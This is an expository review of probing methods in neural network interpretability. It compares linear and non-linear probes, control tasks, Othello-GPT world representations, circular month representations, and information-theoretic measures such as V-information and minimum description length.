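# Probing neural networks whose representations have complicated geometry, and the search for formal criteria

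## What a probe measures and what is meant by geometry

A probe is a small predictor that researchers train on a neural network's internal activity to test whether they can use that activity to recover a property of the input, such as the part of speech of a word or the truth of a statement. The network stays fixed during this training. Probing is a standard method in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks work. Many probes are linear, meaning that they take a weighted sum of the network's internal values. However, some concepts lie on circles, spirals and other curved arrangements inside language models. Researchers disagree about whether a linear probe describes such concepts adequately and, if it does not, how to choose a better one.

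"Geometry" here means the arrangement of a network's internal states as points in space. It includes which inputs produce nearby points, and whether the points for a concept such as "month" fall along a line, around a ring or in separate clumps.

### Activations, layers and the first linear probes

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, and a list of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes one such list per token at every layer. In Gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model, each list has 2,304 entries. An input's representation is the list the network computes for it at a given layer and position, so a probing result always applies to a particular layer and token.

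In a probing experiment, as Belinkov describes it in *Probing Classifiers*, a network f turns an input x into a representation f_l(x) at layer l, and a probe g maps that representation to a property z. The researcher trains and tests g on a separate set of examples for which z is known. The resulting score is hard to interpret mainly because it depends on the probe and those examples as well as on the network.

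Researchers were already training classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical properties in 2015. The linear probe as a general tool goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which studied image classifiers. At each layer, Alain and Bengio took the activations h and fitted softmax(Wh + b), where W is a table of weights, b is a list of constants and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. They blocked the probe's training signal from flowing back into the network, so it trained only W and b. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points in the same system. Fitting such a probe is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. Probes with several layers lose that guarantee, and Alain and Bengio thought it premature to use them.

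In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, the probe's error on held-out images was 0.99 at the input and 0.94 after the first block of layers. It then fell almost without interruption to 0.31 after the last block. This happened even though no layer can hold more information about the category than the input did, which follows from a theorem of information theory called the data-processing inequality. Alain and Bengio explained this by comparing a picture of a lion with a hexadecimal dump of the image file. The dump contains at least as much information, but only the picture would help a person who had to escape the lion. The form of the information improves from layer to layer, and a linear probe measures how well that form suits a linear function.

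In their experiments with a small network for recognising handwritten digits, probe error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers even before training. Random transformations can make a property easier to read, so a good probe score doesn't prove that the network learned the property.

### How researchers train and score a probe

In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026) followed the usual procedure to predict from a language model's activations whether its answer to a trivia question was right. They sampled answers from three small models and recorded the activations at every layer from the tenth upwards. They divided the questions into 20,000 for training, 2,000 for validation and 2,000 for testing, with no overlap. They fitted the probe's weights on the training set, chose the layer using the validation set, and reported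 the score on the test set alone. The separation matters because a probe with thousands of weights can fit accidental patterns in its training examples.

There are several ways to find a linear probe's weights. Logistic regression adjusts them step by step to make the correct labels probable. The difference-of-means method subtracts the average activation of one class from that of the other. Linear discriminant analysis starts from the same difference and corrects it for how the activations vary together. Bhandari and colleagues used a small neural network with three hidden layers as their non-linear probe.

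Three scores recur in the literature:

- Accuracy is the share of held-out examples that the probe classifies correctly. It depends on where the threshold sits and on how common each class is. If 90% of the examples belong to one class, a probe that always names that class scores 90%.
- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random positive example than to a random negative one. It needs no threshold. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking.
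- R² is for properties with numerical values. It equals 1 minus the average squared error divided by the variance of the property. A value of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means that the probe does no better than always guessing the mean.

### Directions, subspaces and manifolds

A linear probe computes w·h + b, where h is the representation, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The weights define a direction in activation space, and the probe's output depends only on how far h lies along it. A non-linear probe is any other function of h, such as one that multiplies activations together or passes them through a small network.

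A subspace consists of all the points that can be reached by combining a few directions. Two directions span a plane, which is flat even inside a space of 2,304 dimensions. Interpretability researchers use "manifold" to mean a curve or curved surface on which the representations of a concept's values lie. In practice they have to construct it. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compressed activations to 64 dimensions, averaged those that belonged to the same weekday or month, and drew a smooth curve through the averages. The parts of the curve between the averages are therefore interpolated.

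In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, where a feature is a property of the input that takes a value. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) trained very small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When each feature was rarely active, the directions representing the five features pointed to the corners of a pentagon. These directions overlap, but this does little harm as long as few features are active together.

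*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separately defines linear storage and linear access, which people often treat as the same thing. A network stores features linearly when its activations are a weighted sum of fixed vectors, one for each feature, with the features' values as the weights. A feature is linearly accessible when a linear probe can recover its value from the activations to within a small error. Under superposition, linear storage does not guarantee linear access, because a reading along one feature's direction also picks up every active feature whose direction overlaps with it.

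"Linear" has another ambiguity that matters for curved shapes. A circle is curved, but it lies in a plane, so two linear functions are enough to read off the position of any point on it. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) accept that the circles they found are linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional flat subspace, but claim that one dimension is not enough to represent them.

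### Four points that no line can separate

Suppose a representation has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, each either +1 or −1, and a point's label is positive when the product x₁x₂ is positive and negative otherwise. Of the four possible points, (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are labeled positive and the other two negative.

A linear probe outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. Its outputs at the two positive points, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), sum to 2b because the weights cancel. Its outputs at the two negative points, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), also sum to 2b. No linear probe can classify all four points correctly, because the first sum would have to be above zero and the second below it. A linear probe can get three right; for example, the rule "x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1" errs only at (−1, −1). The product x₁x₂, which is about as simple as a non-linear function can be, classifies all four correctly.

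Accuracy makes this failure look like partial success, while AUROC and R² make the property look entirely absent. The best linear accuracy on these points is 75%, but every linear probe has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, and the best linear prediction of the product has an R² of 0. The two coordinates nevertheless determine the property completely.

Versions of this problem occur in real networks. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a stone was black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy, but probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move reached 99%. Colour is a product, as in the four-point example, because it depends on whose stone it is combined with whose turn it is. The first probes did worse because they were trained to predict colour, while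 the network had a direction for ownership.

Bhandari and colleagues deliberately built this problem into their trivia study by appending the word "True" or "False" to each answer and asking the probe whether that word agreed with the answer's actual correctness. Neither the answer nor the appended word alone predicts the label. If the models had stored only correctness and the appended word, each along its own direction, linear probes would have performed at chance. On test questions, the best linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.71 for Gemma-2-2b-it, compared with 0.76 for the small neural network. The figures were 0.61 and 0.69 for Llama-3.2-3B, and 0.63 and 0.73 for Qwen2.5-3B. Most likely, the models' own layers had already partly combined the two facts, and the non-linear probe recovered part of what remained.

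### Twelve months on a circle

The twelve months can be placed at equal distances around a circle, like the hours on a clock face. Engels and colleagues found arrangements of this kind for months and weekdays in two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. The order plausibly comes from the training text, since neighbouring months tend to appear in similar contexts, as Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* explains.

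If the twelve months are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, a linear probe can pick out any one of them. A probe for July measures how far each point lies from the centre in July's direction. July scores 1, June and August score 0.87, and the rest score less, so a threshold of 0.9 isolates July. Twelve such probes would identify every month without error, but their accuracy would not show that the months form a circle.

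No direction, however, puts the months in order. Along any line through the circle, the months' positions move one way for half the year and back for the other half, so at most seven consecutive months keep their order. On the line from January to July, February lands on the same spot as December, and March on the same spot as November. A linear probe trained to output the month's number, from 1 to 12, reaches an R² of at most about 0.63, and predicts 5.5 for January and 7.5 for December. A probe with two linear outputs, one for the cosine of the month's angle and one for the sine, solves this because the two values determine the angle, and hence the month, exactly.

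The circle also matters to anyone who wants to change a representation. The straight path from January to July runs through the centre, which is equally far from all twelve months. When Wurgaft and colleagues moved the activations of the language model Llama 3.1 8B along straight lines between months, the predicted answer jumped between months that are not neighbours. When they moved the activations along the fitted curve instead, the answer passed through the months in order.

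Engels and colleagues saw the months cluster around the ring at the corners of a twelve-sided figure, with nothing between the clusters. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether the gaps between weekdays represent anything, such as the time of day. Clock times shifted a weekday's position by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days lay 44 to 60 degrees apart. They concluded that the model has seven discrete states that happen to lie in a circle. Compared with a continuous manifold, a ring of separate points is therefore weaker evidence that the whole ring is meaningful, and the plot alone does not distinguish the two.

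### Presence, shape and use

The two examples separate three questions that a single probe score tends to run together.

In the four-point example, the information is fully present in the activations, so an AUROC of 0.5 from a linear probe does not show that information is absent. Strictly, information is present if any possible function of the activations recovers it, and no experiment tries every function.

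A probe's accuracy does not determine the shape in which the network stores a property. Probing could identify each month separately with perfect accuracy whether the network arranges the months in a ring or in twelve unrelated clumps. The shape also depends on how the researcher defines the property, as with the Othello stones. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linear representation has no definite meaning unless it specifies the model, layer, property and dataset.

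A probe can find structure in a network's representations, but it cannot show whether the network uses that structure, because the researcher trains the probe afterwards and it plays no part in the network's computation. For example, Llama-3.1-8B represents the months on a circle, but Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that it answers "what month is six months after August?" with the same machinery it uses for ordinary sums. By transplanting activations between prompts, they showed that the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February, rather than turning the circle halfway round.

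Researchers take five main positions on how to probe representations. Advocates of simple linear probes consider a weak probe safer because a powerful one may learn the task by itself, which researchers check for with control tasks whose labels are random. Others want to measure information and argue, as Pimentel and colleagues do in Belinkov's account, that the most powerful probe gives the best estimate of what a representation contains. Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues for methods fitted to the curved shapes that concepts actually take. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) derives the choice of probe from symmetry. It requires that a family of simple probes stay the same under changes of coordinates that don't affect the network's outputs, and only polynomials up to a fixed degree meet this requirement. Advocates of testing by intervention count a probe's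 finding as part of the network's computation only if changing the representation changes the output as predicted.

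## The case for simple linear probes

Advocates of simple probes start from the fact that a probe is itself a trained model. The more a probe can compute, the more its success may reflect its own work rather than the network's. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post on the method of control tasks described below, compares probing to training a neural network to recognise objects in a camera's pictures. Nobody would conclude from the network's success that the camera had learned to recognise objects. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, the interpretability researcher Nanda describes the extreme case for a network trained on the board game Othello. A powerful enough probe could recover the list of moves from the network's activations and work out the board from them, even if the network had never done so.

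The second argument is that a linear probe takes a weighted sum of activations, which is also the first thing a neuron in the next layer does. If a linear probe can read a feature, the next layer can read it in one step. Nanda describes networks as a series of matrix multiplications with some non-linear steps in between, so he expects them to store useful features as directions.

This reasoning is still the usual justification for linear probes. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) uses them because a non-linear probe might solve the task on its own. In its preliminary experiments, non-linear probes scored higher, but the pattern across models and layers was the same.

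### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure how much a probe can do without the network's help. They worked with part-of-speech tagging, in which each word in a sentence receives one of 45 tags, such as "adjective" or "singular noun". The representations came from the first layer of ELMo, a language model released in 2018. The procedure has four steps:

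1. Train a probe on the real tags and record its accuracy on held-out sentences.
2. For every distinct word in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 tags at random, about as often as each tag occurs in real text. If "dog" draws "adverb", then "dog" is an adverb wherever it appears.
3. Train a probe of the same kind, with the same settings, on these random tags. This is the control task.
4. Subtract the control accuracy from the real accuracy. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

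ELMo cannot have learned the random tags, because Hewitt and Liang assigned them after it was trained. The probe has to memorise the tag for each word, so on held-out sentences it can do better than chance only for words that appeared in its training data. High control accuracy therefore means that the probe has a large capacity to memorise.

| Probe | Real accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity |
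|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Multilayer perceptron, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Multilayer perceptron, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a small neural network with at least one layer of hidden units between input and output. An MLP with 1,000 hidden units beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real task and by more than 21 points on the random one, so its small advantage on real tags could easily come from memorising. Reducing the hidden units to ten barely lowered accuracy and removed much of the memorising. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, did not help on this task.

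Selectivity can also change the comparison between layers. A linear probe for parts of speech was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). The first layer is closer to the input words, so the probe may have scored higher there by recognising individual words, not because the layer represents parts of speech better. Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang preferred to compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

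Hewitt and Liang found that an MLP outperformed the simple probe on another task, which was to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. The simple probe was bilinear, meaning that it scores a pair of words by multiplying their representations together through a matrix of weights. After they tuned every probe for selectivity, the best MLP reached 92.8% accuracy and the bilinear probe 91.0%. They concluded that a bilinear function misses some of ELMo's information about sentence structure, and that a carefully constrained MLP is sometimes the better choice.

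Control accuracy also depends on the representation, since a probe can look up a word's random tag only if the activations reveal which word it is. This affected the results in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which tested a probe that works by prompting the language model. The probe learned random tags with 74.48% accuracy, which made it seem the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests had indicated the opposite. Pimentel and colleagues object in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) that control tasks bear little resemblance to natural language, because the ideal way to solve them is pure memorisation.

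Researchers have since adapted the method to other kinds of shortcut, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, still presents it as the check on a probe's capacity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's written-out reasoning would lead to a correct direct answer when transplanted. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. To test for this, one control gave all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers of main interest beat the shuffled control, by an average AUROC margin of about 0.28 on a Llama model and 0.26 on a Qwen model.

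A control task of this kind detects a probe that memorises. It is much less sensitive to a probe that combines two stored features by a general rule, because this takes only a few hidden units. The best-known example comes from Othello.

### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move flips the opposing discs that it traps in a line between two of the mover's own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only the sequence of squares played, not the board or the rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. They also trained it without any games that opened on the square C5, a quarter of all possible games. It could not have memorised those games, yet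 its predictions were illegal only 0.02% of the time on a set of games that included them.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The linear probe's lowest error at any layer was 20.4%, only about six points better than on an untrained copy of the network. An MLP with one hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%. They inferred that if the network represented the board at all, the representation had no simple linear form. They also adjusted the activations until the MLP's output showed a board with one disc changed. The network's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board, so the MLP had evidently found something that the network used.

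Nanda suspected that the network stored simpler features linearly and that the MLP probe was computing the board from them. He noticed that some individual neurons fired on every other move. One seemed to respond to "D1 is white and E2 is black" on odd moves and to the reverse on even moves. This makes sense for a network that predicts both players' moves. Swapping every disc's colour turns black's legal moves into white's, so the legal moves depend on which discs belong to the player whose turn it is.

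Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, retrained linear probes with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty".

| Probe | Labels | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| MLP | black, white, empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | not tested | 0.4% |

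*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also reached 99.5% accuracy with the new labels, and found that a linear probe works even on a one-layer version of the network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and concluded that all of them learn the layout of the board.

The relabelling shows that the MLP's success was not evidence of a non-linear code. Labelling the discs black and white had given the linear probe the four-point problem. Nanda guesses that the MLP read off "white is to move" and "this disc is mine" and combined them. Its 1.7% error correctly measured how well one can recover the board, but was a poor guide to how the network stores it. Chris Olah, another interpretability researcher, had predicted a linear representation in a discussion with Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote both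 papers and at the time expected a truly non-linear one.

Knowing the directions also made the network easier to change. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" vector to the activations to turn an opponent's disc into the player's own. The average number of wrong move predictions for the altered board fell from 2.72 to 0.10, compared with 0.12 for the more elaborate method of Li and colleagues.

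Linear probes also make it easier to trace where a feature came from. In a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, the activations at each token are the sum of the outputs of earlier components. A linear probe's reading of that sum equals the sum of its readings of the parts, so researchers can calculate each component's contribution separately. Nanda and colleagues used this to find where the network computes which squares are empty. The probe's accuracy at identifying empty squares was 76.8% before the first layer's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, and 98.9% after them. The vectors those heads output for a played square point almost opposite to the probe's "empty" direction, with an average cosine similarity of −0.862, where −1 would be exactly opposite.

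The episode is weaker support for using linear probes alone. A researcher who had tried only linear probes for colour would have seen a 20% error and might well have concluded that the network did not represent the board. The MLP probe's result was a good reason to keep looking, and the right labels came from inspecting neurons. Nanda counts the finding as only moderate evidence that networks store features linearly, because Othello-GPT is a toy model of a much simpler world than language.

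### What flexibility costs in small samples

A flexible probe can also do worse than a linear one. It can more easily fit chance patterns in its training data, and many probing studies have only a few hundred labelled examples.

Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, measured this drawback on probes that detect which of two demographic groups a sentence mentions, such as "man" or "woman". They used six language models, four attributes (gender, race, religion and age) and three kinds of dataset, in which 10%, 30% or 100% of the sentences mentioned a group and any others were neutral, with random labels. Each of the 72 resulting settings had 300 sentences. They compared logistic regression with an MLP and with a kernel support vector machine, which can draw curved boundaries.

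The median change in AUROC relative to the linear probe was −0.015 for the MLP and −0.068 for the kernel method. The MLP beat the linear probe by more than 0.005 in only four of the 72 settings, and the kernel method did so in none. Three of the MLP's four gains were on BERT, an older Google model, and the largest was 0.035. The linear probe detected the attribute at a calibrated significance level in 69 settings, the MLP in 53 and the kernel method in 46.

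However, these tests suit linear probes. In the main experiment, linear probes reached an AUROC of 1.000 whenever every sentence contained an explicit word marking its group, so a third of the 72 settings left almost no room for improvement. Hai and Li's theory also models the two groups as clouds of points with the same bell-shaped spread, for which the best possible classifier is linear.

A separate experiment tested curved data, using artificial points on spheres. A linear probe depends on the straight-line distance between two groups, which cannot exceed the sphere's diameter, however far apart the groups lie along the surface. In principle, a probe that followed the surface could do better. But with noise in every direction, neither non-linear probe beat the linear one in any case where the possible gain was appreciable. Even a scoring rule that was given the true sphere and measured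 distances along it had an AUROC within 0.002 of the linear probe's. Curvature gives a non-linear probe an advantage only if positions along the curve can still be recovered despite the noise.

Other results suggest that the penalty for using an MLP shrinks with more data. In *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026), an MLP trained on 565 examples to identify misconceptions did worse than a linear probe in 11 of 12 comparisons. On a different dataset, with 15,384 examples labelled by concept, it did better in all 12, by at most 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. The tasks also differ, so the sample size may not explain the change. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026), which looks for signs of false answers in mixed Hindi and English, found that MLPs rarely helped much and did much worse than linear probes when examples of one class were scarce. In medical question answering,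 *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports an average gain of 0.037 AUROC from an MLP, but the gain was clearly larger than the statistical uncertainty in only one of 16 combinations of model and writing style.

An MLP probe may also outperform a linear probe by using information from the input words rather than anything the network has computed. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) probed CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, for spatial relations such as "left of". At the second layer, an MLP scored 0.214 on the paper's index of spatial information, but the same MLP scored 0.218 when given only an unordered list of the caption's words. By the tenth layer, the MLP no longer outperformed a linear probe.

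### Probing after linear removal

Researchers sometimes subtract one property from the activations to see what else they contain. Steier (2026), in *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models*, did this with networks that predict molecular properties. He wanted to know how well they represent a molecule's geometry (how its atoms are arranged). Many molecular properties also depend on composition (which elements the molecule contains and in what proportions), so he had to remove composition first.

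Steier described each molecule's composition with six numbers: the fractions of carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen, oxygen and fluorine, and the number of atoms. He fitted a linear regression to predict the activations from these numbers, then subtracted its predictions from the activations. As a check, he trained probes on the remainder to predict average atomic mass, which depends only on composition. Ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights, scored an R² of about −0.003. Gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, scored between 0.68 and 0.95 across six networks.

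The subtraction had removed only the part of the activations that varies linearly with composition. If one activation tracks the square of the carbon fraction, subtracting the best straight line leaves a curved remainder. A tree can partly recover the carbon fraction from this remainder, but a linear probe cannot. Steier therefore recommends linear probes for activations treated this way, and warns that researchers who use non-linear ones risk crediting a network with information they meant to remove.

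The contrast is weaker evidence for ridge regression than it appears. Average atomic mass is a weighted sum of the element fractions, so after the subtraction no linear probe could have found it in the training data, and a score near zero follows. The trees' score correctly showed that the activations still contained information about composition, but it would be a mistake to treat that score as a measure of geometry, because removing a property linearly hides it only from linear probes.

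### Whether networks share the preference

The main objection to this position is that training does not reward a network for storing features where a linear probe can find them. Researchers prefer linear probes for a separate reason, which is that they are easy to interpret and unlikely to give misleading results. Whether a representation is linear also depends on the variable the researcher chooses. Nanda and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes gravity and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance non-linearly, but it linearly represents squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law.

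Advocates reply that the network also has to extract information from its own activations. Each layer begins by computing weighted sums of those activations, so a feature stored along a direction is easy to use. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) attributes linear readability to constraints that the architecture imposes, whereas earlier work had mostly just documented it.

This reply needs some care, because a layer does more than compute weighted sums. A transformer layer contains an MLP with a hidden layer much like that of a non-linear probe, and it could multiply ownership by turn as easily as Li and colleagues' probe did. But if it wrote the result back into the activations, a linear probe would find it at the next layer. Running linear probes at every layer can therefore show when a feature becomes available. In Othello-GPT, linear accuracy for colour stayed near 75% from the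 second probed layer to the last. The network could have computed colour, but apparently had no use for it.

Linear probes can miss features that a network uses. A network could combine two facts within a single layer and use the result there without ever writing it out. Attention heads also compare pairs of tokens by multiplying their representations, which no linear probe on a single token can reproduce. A linear probe's success is therefore stronger evidence that a feature is ready for use than its failure is that the feature is absent. Hai and Li keep non-linear probes as a diagnostic because if one beats the linear probe, as happened in a few cases with BERT, the linear probe is probably performing worse than the data allow.

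## The case for measuring information

Hewitt and Liang asked whether an accurate probe shows that a representation encodes linguistic structure, or only that the probe has learned the task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* rejects this as a false choice. If the purpose of probing is to find out how much a representation reveals about a property, a probe should learn the task well, and researchers should use the most accurate one they can train.

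The argument uses a measure from information theory. The entropy of a property T, written H(T), is the average uncertainty about its value in bits, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. For the part-of-speech tags in the paper's English text, it was 3.61 bits. H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal observer who sees the representation R. The mutual information is the difference between the two:

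I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Nobody can calculate H(T | R) directly, because the true probability of each tag given each representation is unknown, but a probe provides an upper bound on it. The probe assigns a probability q to each possible tag, and its cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ q over the correct tags. This average equals H(T | R) plus a nonnegative penalty for the gap between the probe's probabilities and the true ones. H(T) minus the cross-entropy is therefore a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. For each estimate, the researchers trained 50 multilayer perceptrons with randomly chosen settings and kept the one with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data.

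### No layer holds more than the input

The same mathematics has an awkward consequence. A network such as BERT computes its representations from the sentence S alone, and by the data-processing inequality this cannot add information:

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)).

If no two sentences produce the same representations, a sentence can in principle be recovered from its representations. This is a mild assumption, since there are only countably many sentences and a continuum of possible vectors. Recovering the sentence is also a form of processing, so the inequality holds in the other direction too, and the two quantities must be equal. BERT's representations therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the raw text does, and so would those of an untrained network that keeps sentences distinct. The paper accepts this result and calls the search for syntax in such representations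 "nonsensical" under its own definition.

It tries to recover a meaningful question with control functions. A control function c removes some of what a representation contains. The paper's examples work out which word a representation belongs to and replace the representation with a fixed vector for that word, the same in every sentence. The "gain" is the information lost in this step:

gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

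The control, a standard set of fixed word vectors called fastText, left 0.39 bits of uncertainty about English part-of-speech tags. BERT left 0.23 bits, so the gain was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the total. BERT did better than fastText in only five of the eleven languages tested. For dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between two words, it did better in all eleven, but by at most 12%.

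The estimated gain for Turkish part-of-speech tags was −0.13 bits, although the true gain cannot be negative. The estimate was negative because the probe on BERT's representations fell further short of an ideal observer than the probe on fastText's vectors did. With ideal probes, the gain would equal the information about a word's tag that the rest of the sentence adds to the word itself. That amount is a property of Turkish, so it would be the same for every network that keeps sentences distinct. The paper concludes that researchers should instead find a rigorous way to measure how easily a probe can extract information.

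### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had proposed a suitable measure shortly before. They replace the ideal observer with one who can use only the functions in a chosen set V, such as all linear probes. In their notation, f[x] is the probability distribution that a function f predicts after seeing x, and f[∅] is what it predicts after seeing nothing. The remaining uncertainty about Y is the lowest average penalty that any function in V can achieve:

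H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[x](y)]

H_V(Y | ∅) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[∅](y)]

The V-information, also called usable information, is how much X reduces this uncertainty:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

Here "inf" means the lowest value the set can reach or approach, and E is the average over the data. Xu and colleagues also require that V let the observer ignore X, for instance by setting some weights to zero. This ensures V-information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information.

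The four-point example, in which the label is the product of two coordinates, shows why processing can raise V-information. Suppose the four points are equally common and V is the set of linear probes with a softmax. The uncertainty about the label is one bit before a probe sees the coordinates. A linear probe that sees them can do no better than give each label a probability of one half, so the uncertainty is still one bit and the V-information is zero. If the next layer multiplies the coordinates and writes the product into the activations, a linear probe can predict the label with arbitrarily high confidence, and the V-information rises to one bit. The mutual information is one bit at both layers. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which has the same mutual information with its topic as the plain text but is almost useless to a reader without the key.

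Hewitt makes the same point in *Conditional Probing and Usable Information* with three imaginary boxes. Each box receives a hard logic problem, which is to set variables to true or false so that a long formula is true. The "gold box" prints a solution as a string of ones and zeros. The "unk box" also prints a complete solution, but in the words "blep" and "fren", and a coin toss when the box was built decided which word means true. The "id box" prints only a serial number unique to that problem.

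Mutual information does not distinguish the three boxes, because an observer with unlimited computing power who knew which number belonged to which problem could work out the solution from any of their outputs. V-information does distinguish them if V contains only word-for-word translations. The gold and unk boxes then provide all the information about the solution, and the id box provides none. Hewitt thinks neural networks are often like the unk box, in that they have done most of the computation needed to identify a linguistic feature and the probe only has to learn the code.

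Two common probing scores, R² and cross-entropy, are related to V-information. Xu and colleagues show that when V consists of linear predictions of a number with a fixed spread of error, V-information equals R² multiplied by the variance of the property. The linear R² of 0.63 for the number of a month on a circle therefore measures usable information for this particular set of probes. For classification, a researcher who reports a probe's cross-entropy can estimate V-information by subtracting it from the cross-entropy of a predictor that is given no representation.

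### Information beyond a baseline

Researchers often judge a representation by subtracting the probing score of a simpler baseline from its own. Hewitt's post shows how this can mislead. In one example sentence, a baseline probe given each word without its context tags 75% of the words correctly. It fails on words such as "record" when they don't have their most common tag. A representation that encoded only the tags of those words would score 25%. The subtraction would give −50 points, even though the representation supplies exactly the information the baseline lacks.

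Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by giving one probe the baseline B together with the representation R, giving another probe the baseline alone, and comparing the two:

I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R)

In the example, the combined probe scores 100% and the difference is 25 points. If the baseline B can be computed from the representation R, an ideal observer does not need the combined probe, because R already contains everything in B. A limited observer might be unable to extract B from R, so the researcher has to supply B.

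Hewitt and Liang had suspected that ELMo's first layer outscored its second on parts of speech because it made individual words easier to recognise. Hewitt and colleagues tested this with conditional probing, using linear probes and taking the input word vectors as the baseline. Ordinary subtraction gave the first layer 0.20 bits and the second 0.16. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the difference disappeared. In RoBERTa, a twelve-layer language model, ordinary subtraction suggested that information about parts of speech faded in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the part already available from the input words faded. It did not change the pattern across layers for named entities or sentiment.

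The choice of baseline determines what the result means. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) sets its floor with the same kind of baseline, but derives that baseline from the scientific question rather than from another layer of the network.

### Counting the probe's effort

V-information depends on the best function in V, however many examples a researcher needs to find it. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, include that effort in the score. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the representations, only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. In their "online code", this works as follows:

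1. Alice and Bob agree on a type of probe, a training procedure and a random seed.
2. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without using a probe, which costs log₂ K bits for each label when there are K possible labels.
3. Both train the same probe on the labels sent so far. Alice uses its predictions to encode the next block, so each label costs −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the probe gave to it.
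4. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat the process with blocks that roughly double in size, until Bob has all the labels.

If t₁, t₂, … , t_S mark the ends of the blocks, the total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(labels t_i + 1 to t_{i+1} | their representations),

where p_i is the probe trained on the first t_i labels and the sum runs from i = 1 to S − 1. A probe that learns the pattern from a few examples makes the later blocks cheap. With the 45 tags that Hewitt and Liang used, the labels in the first block cost about 5.5 bits each, but a probe that gives the correct tag a probability of 0.9 reduces this to 0.15 bits.

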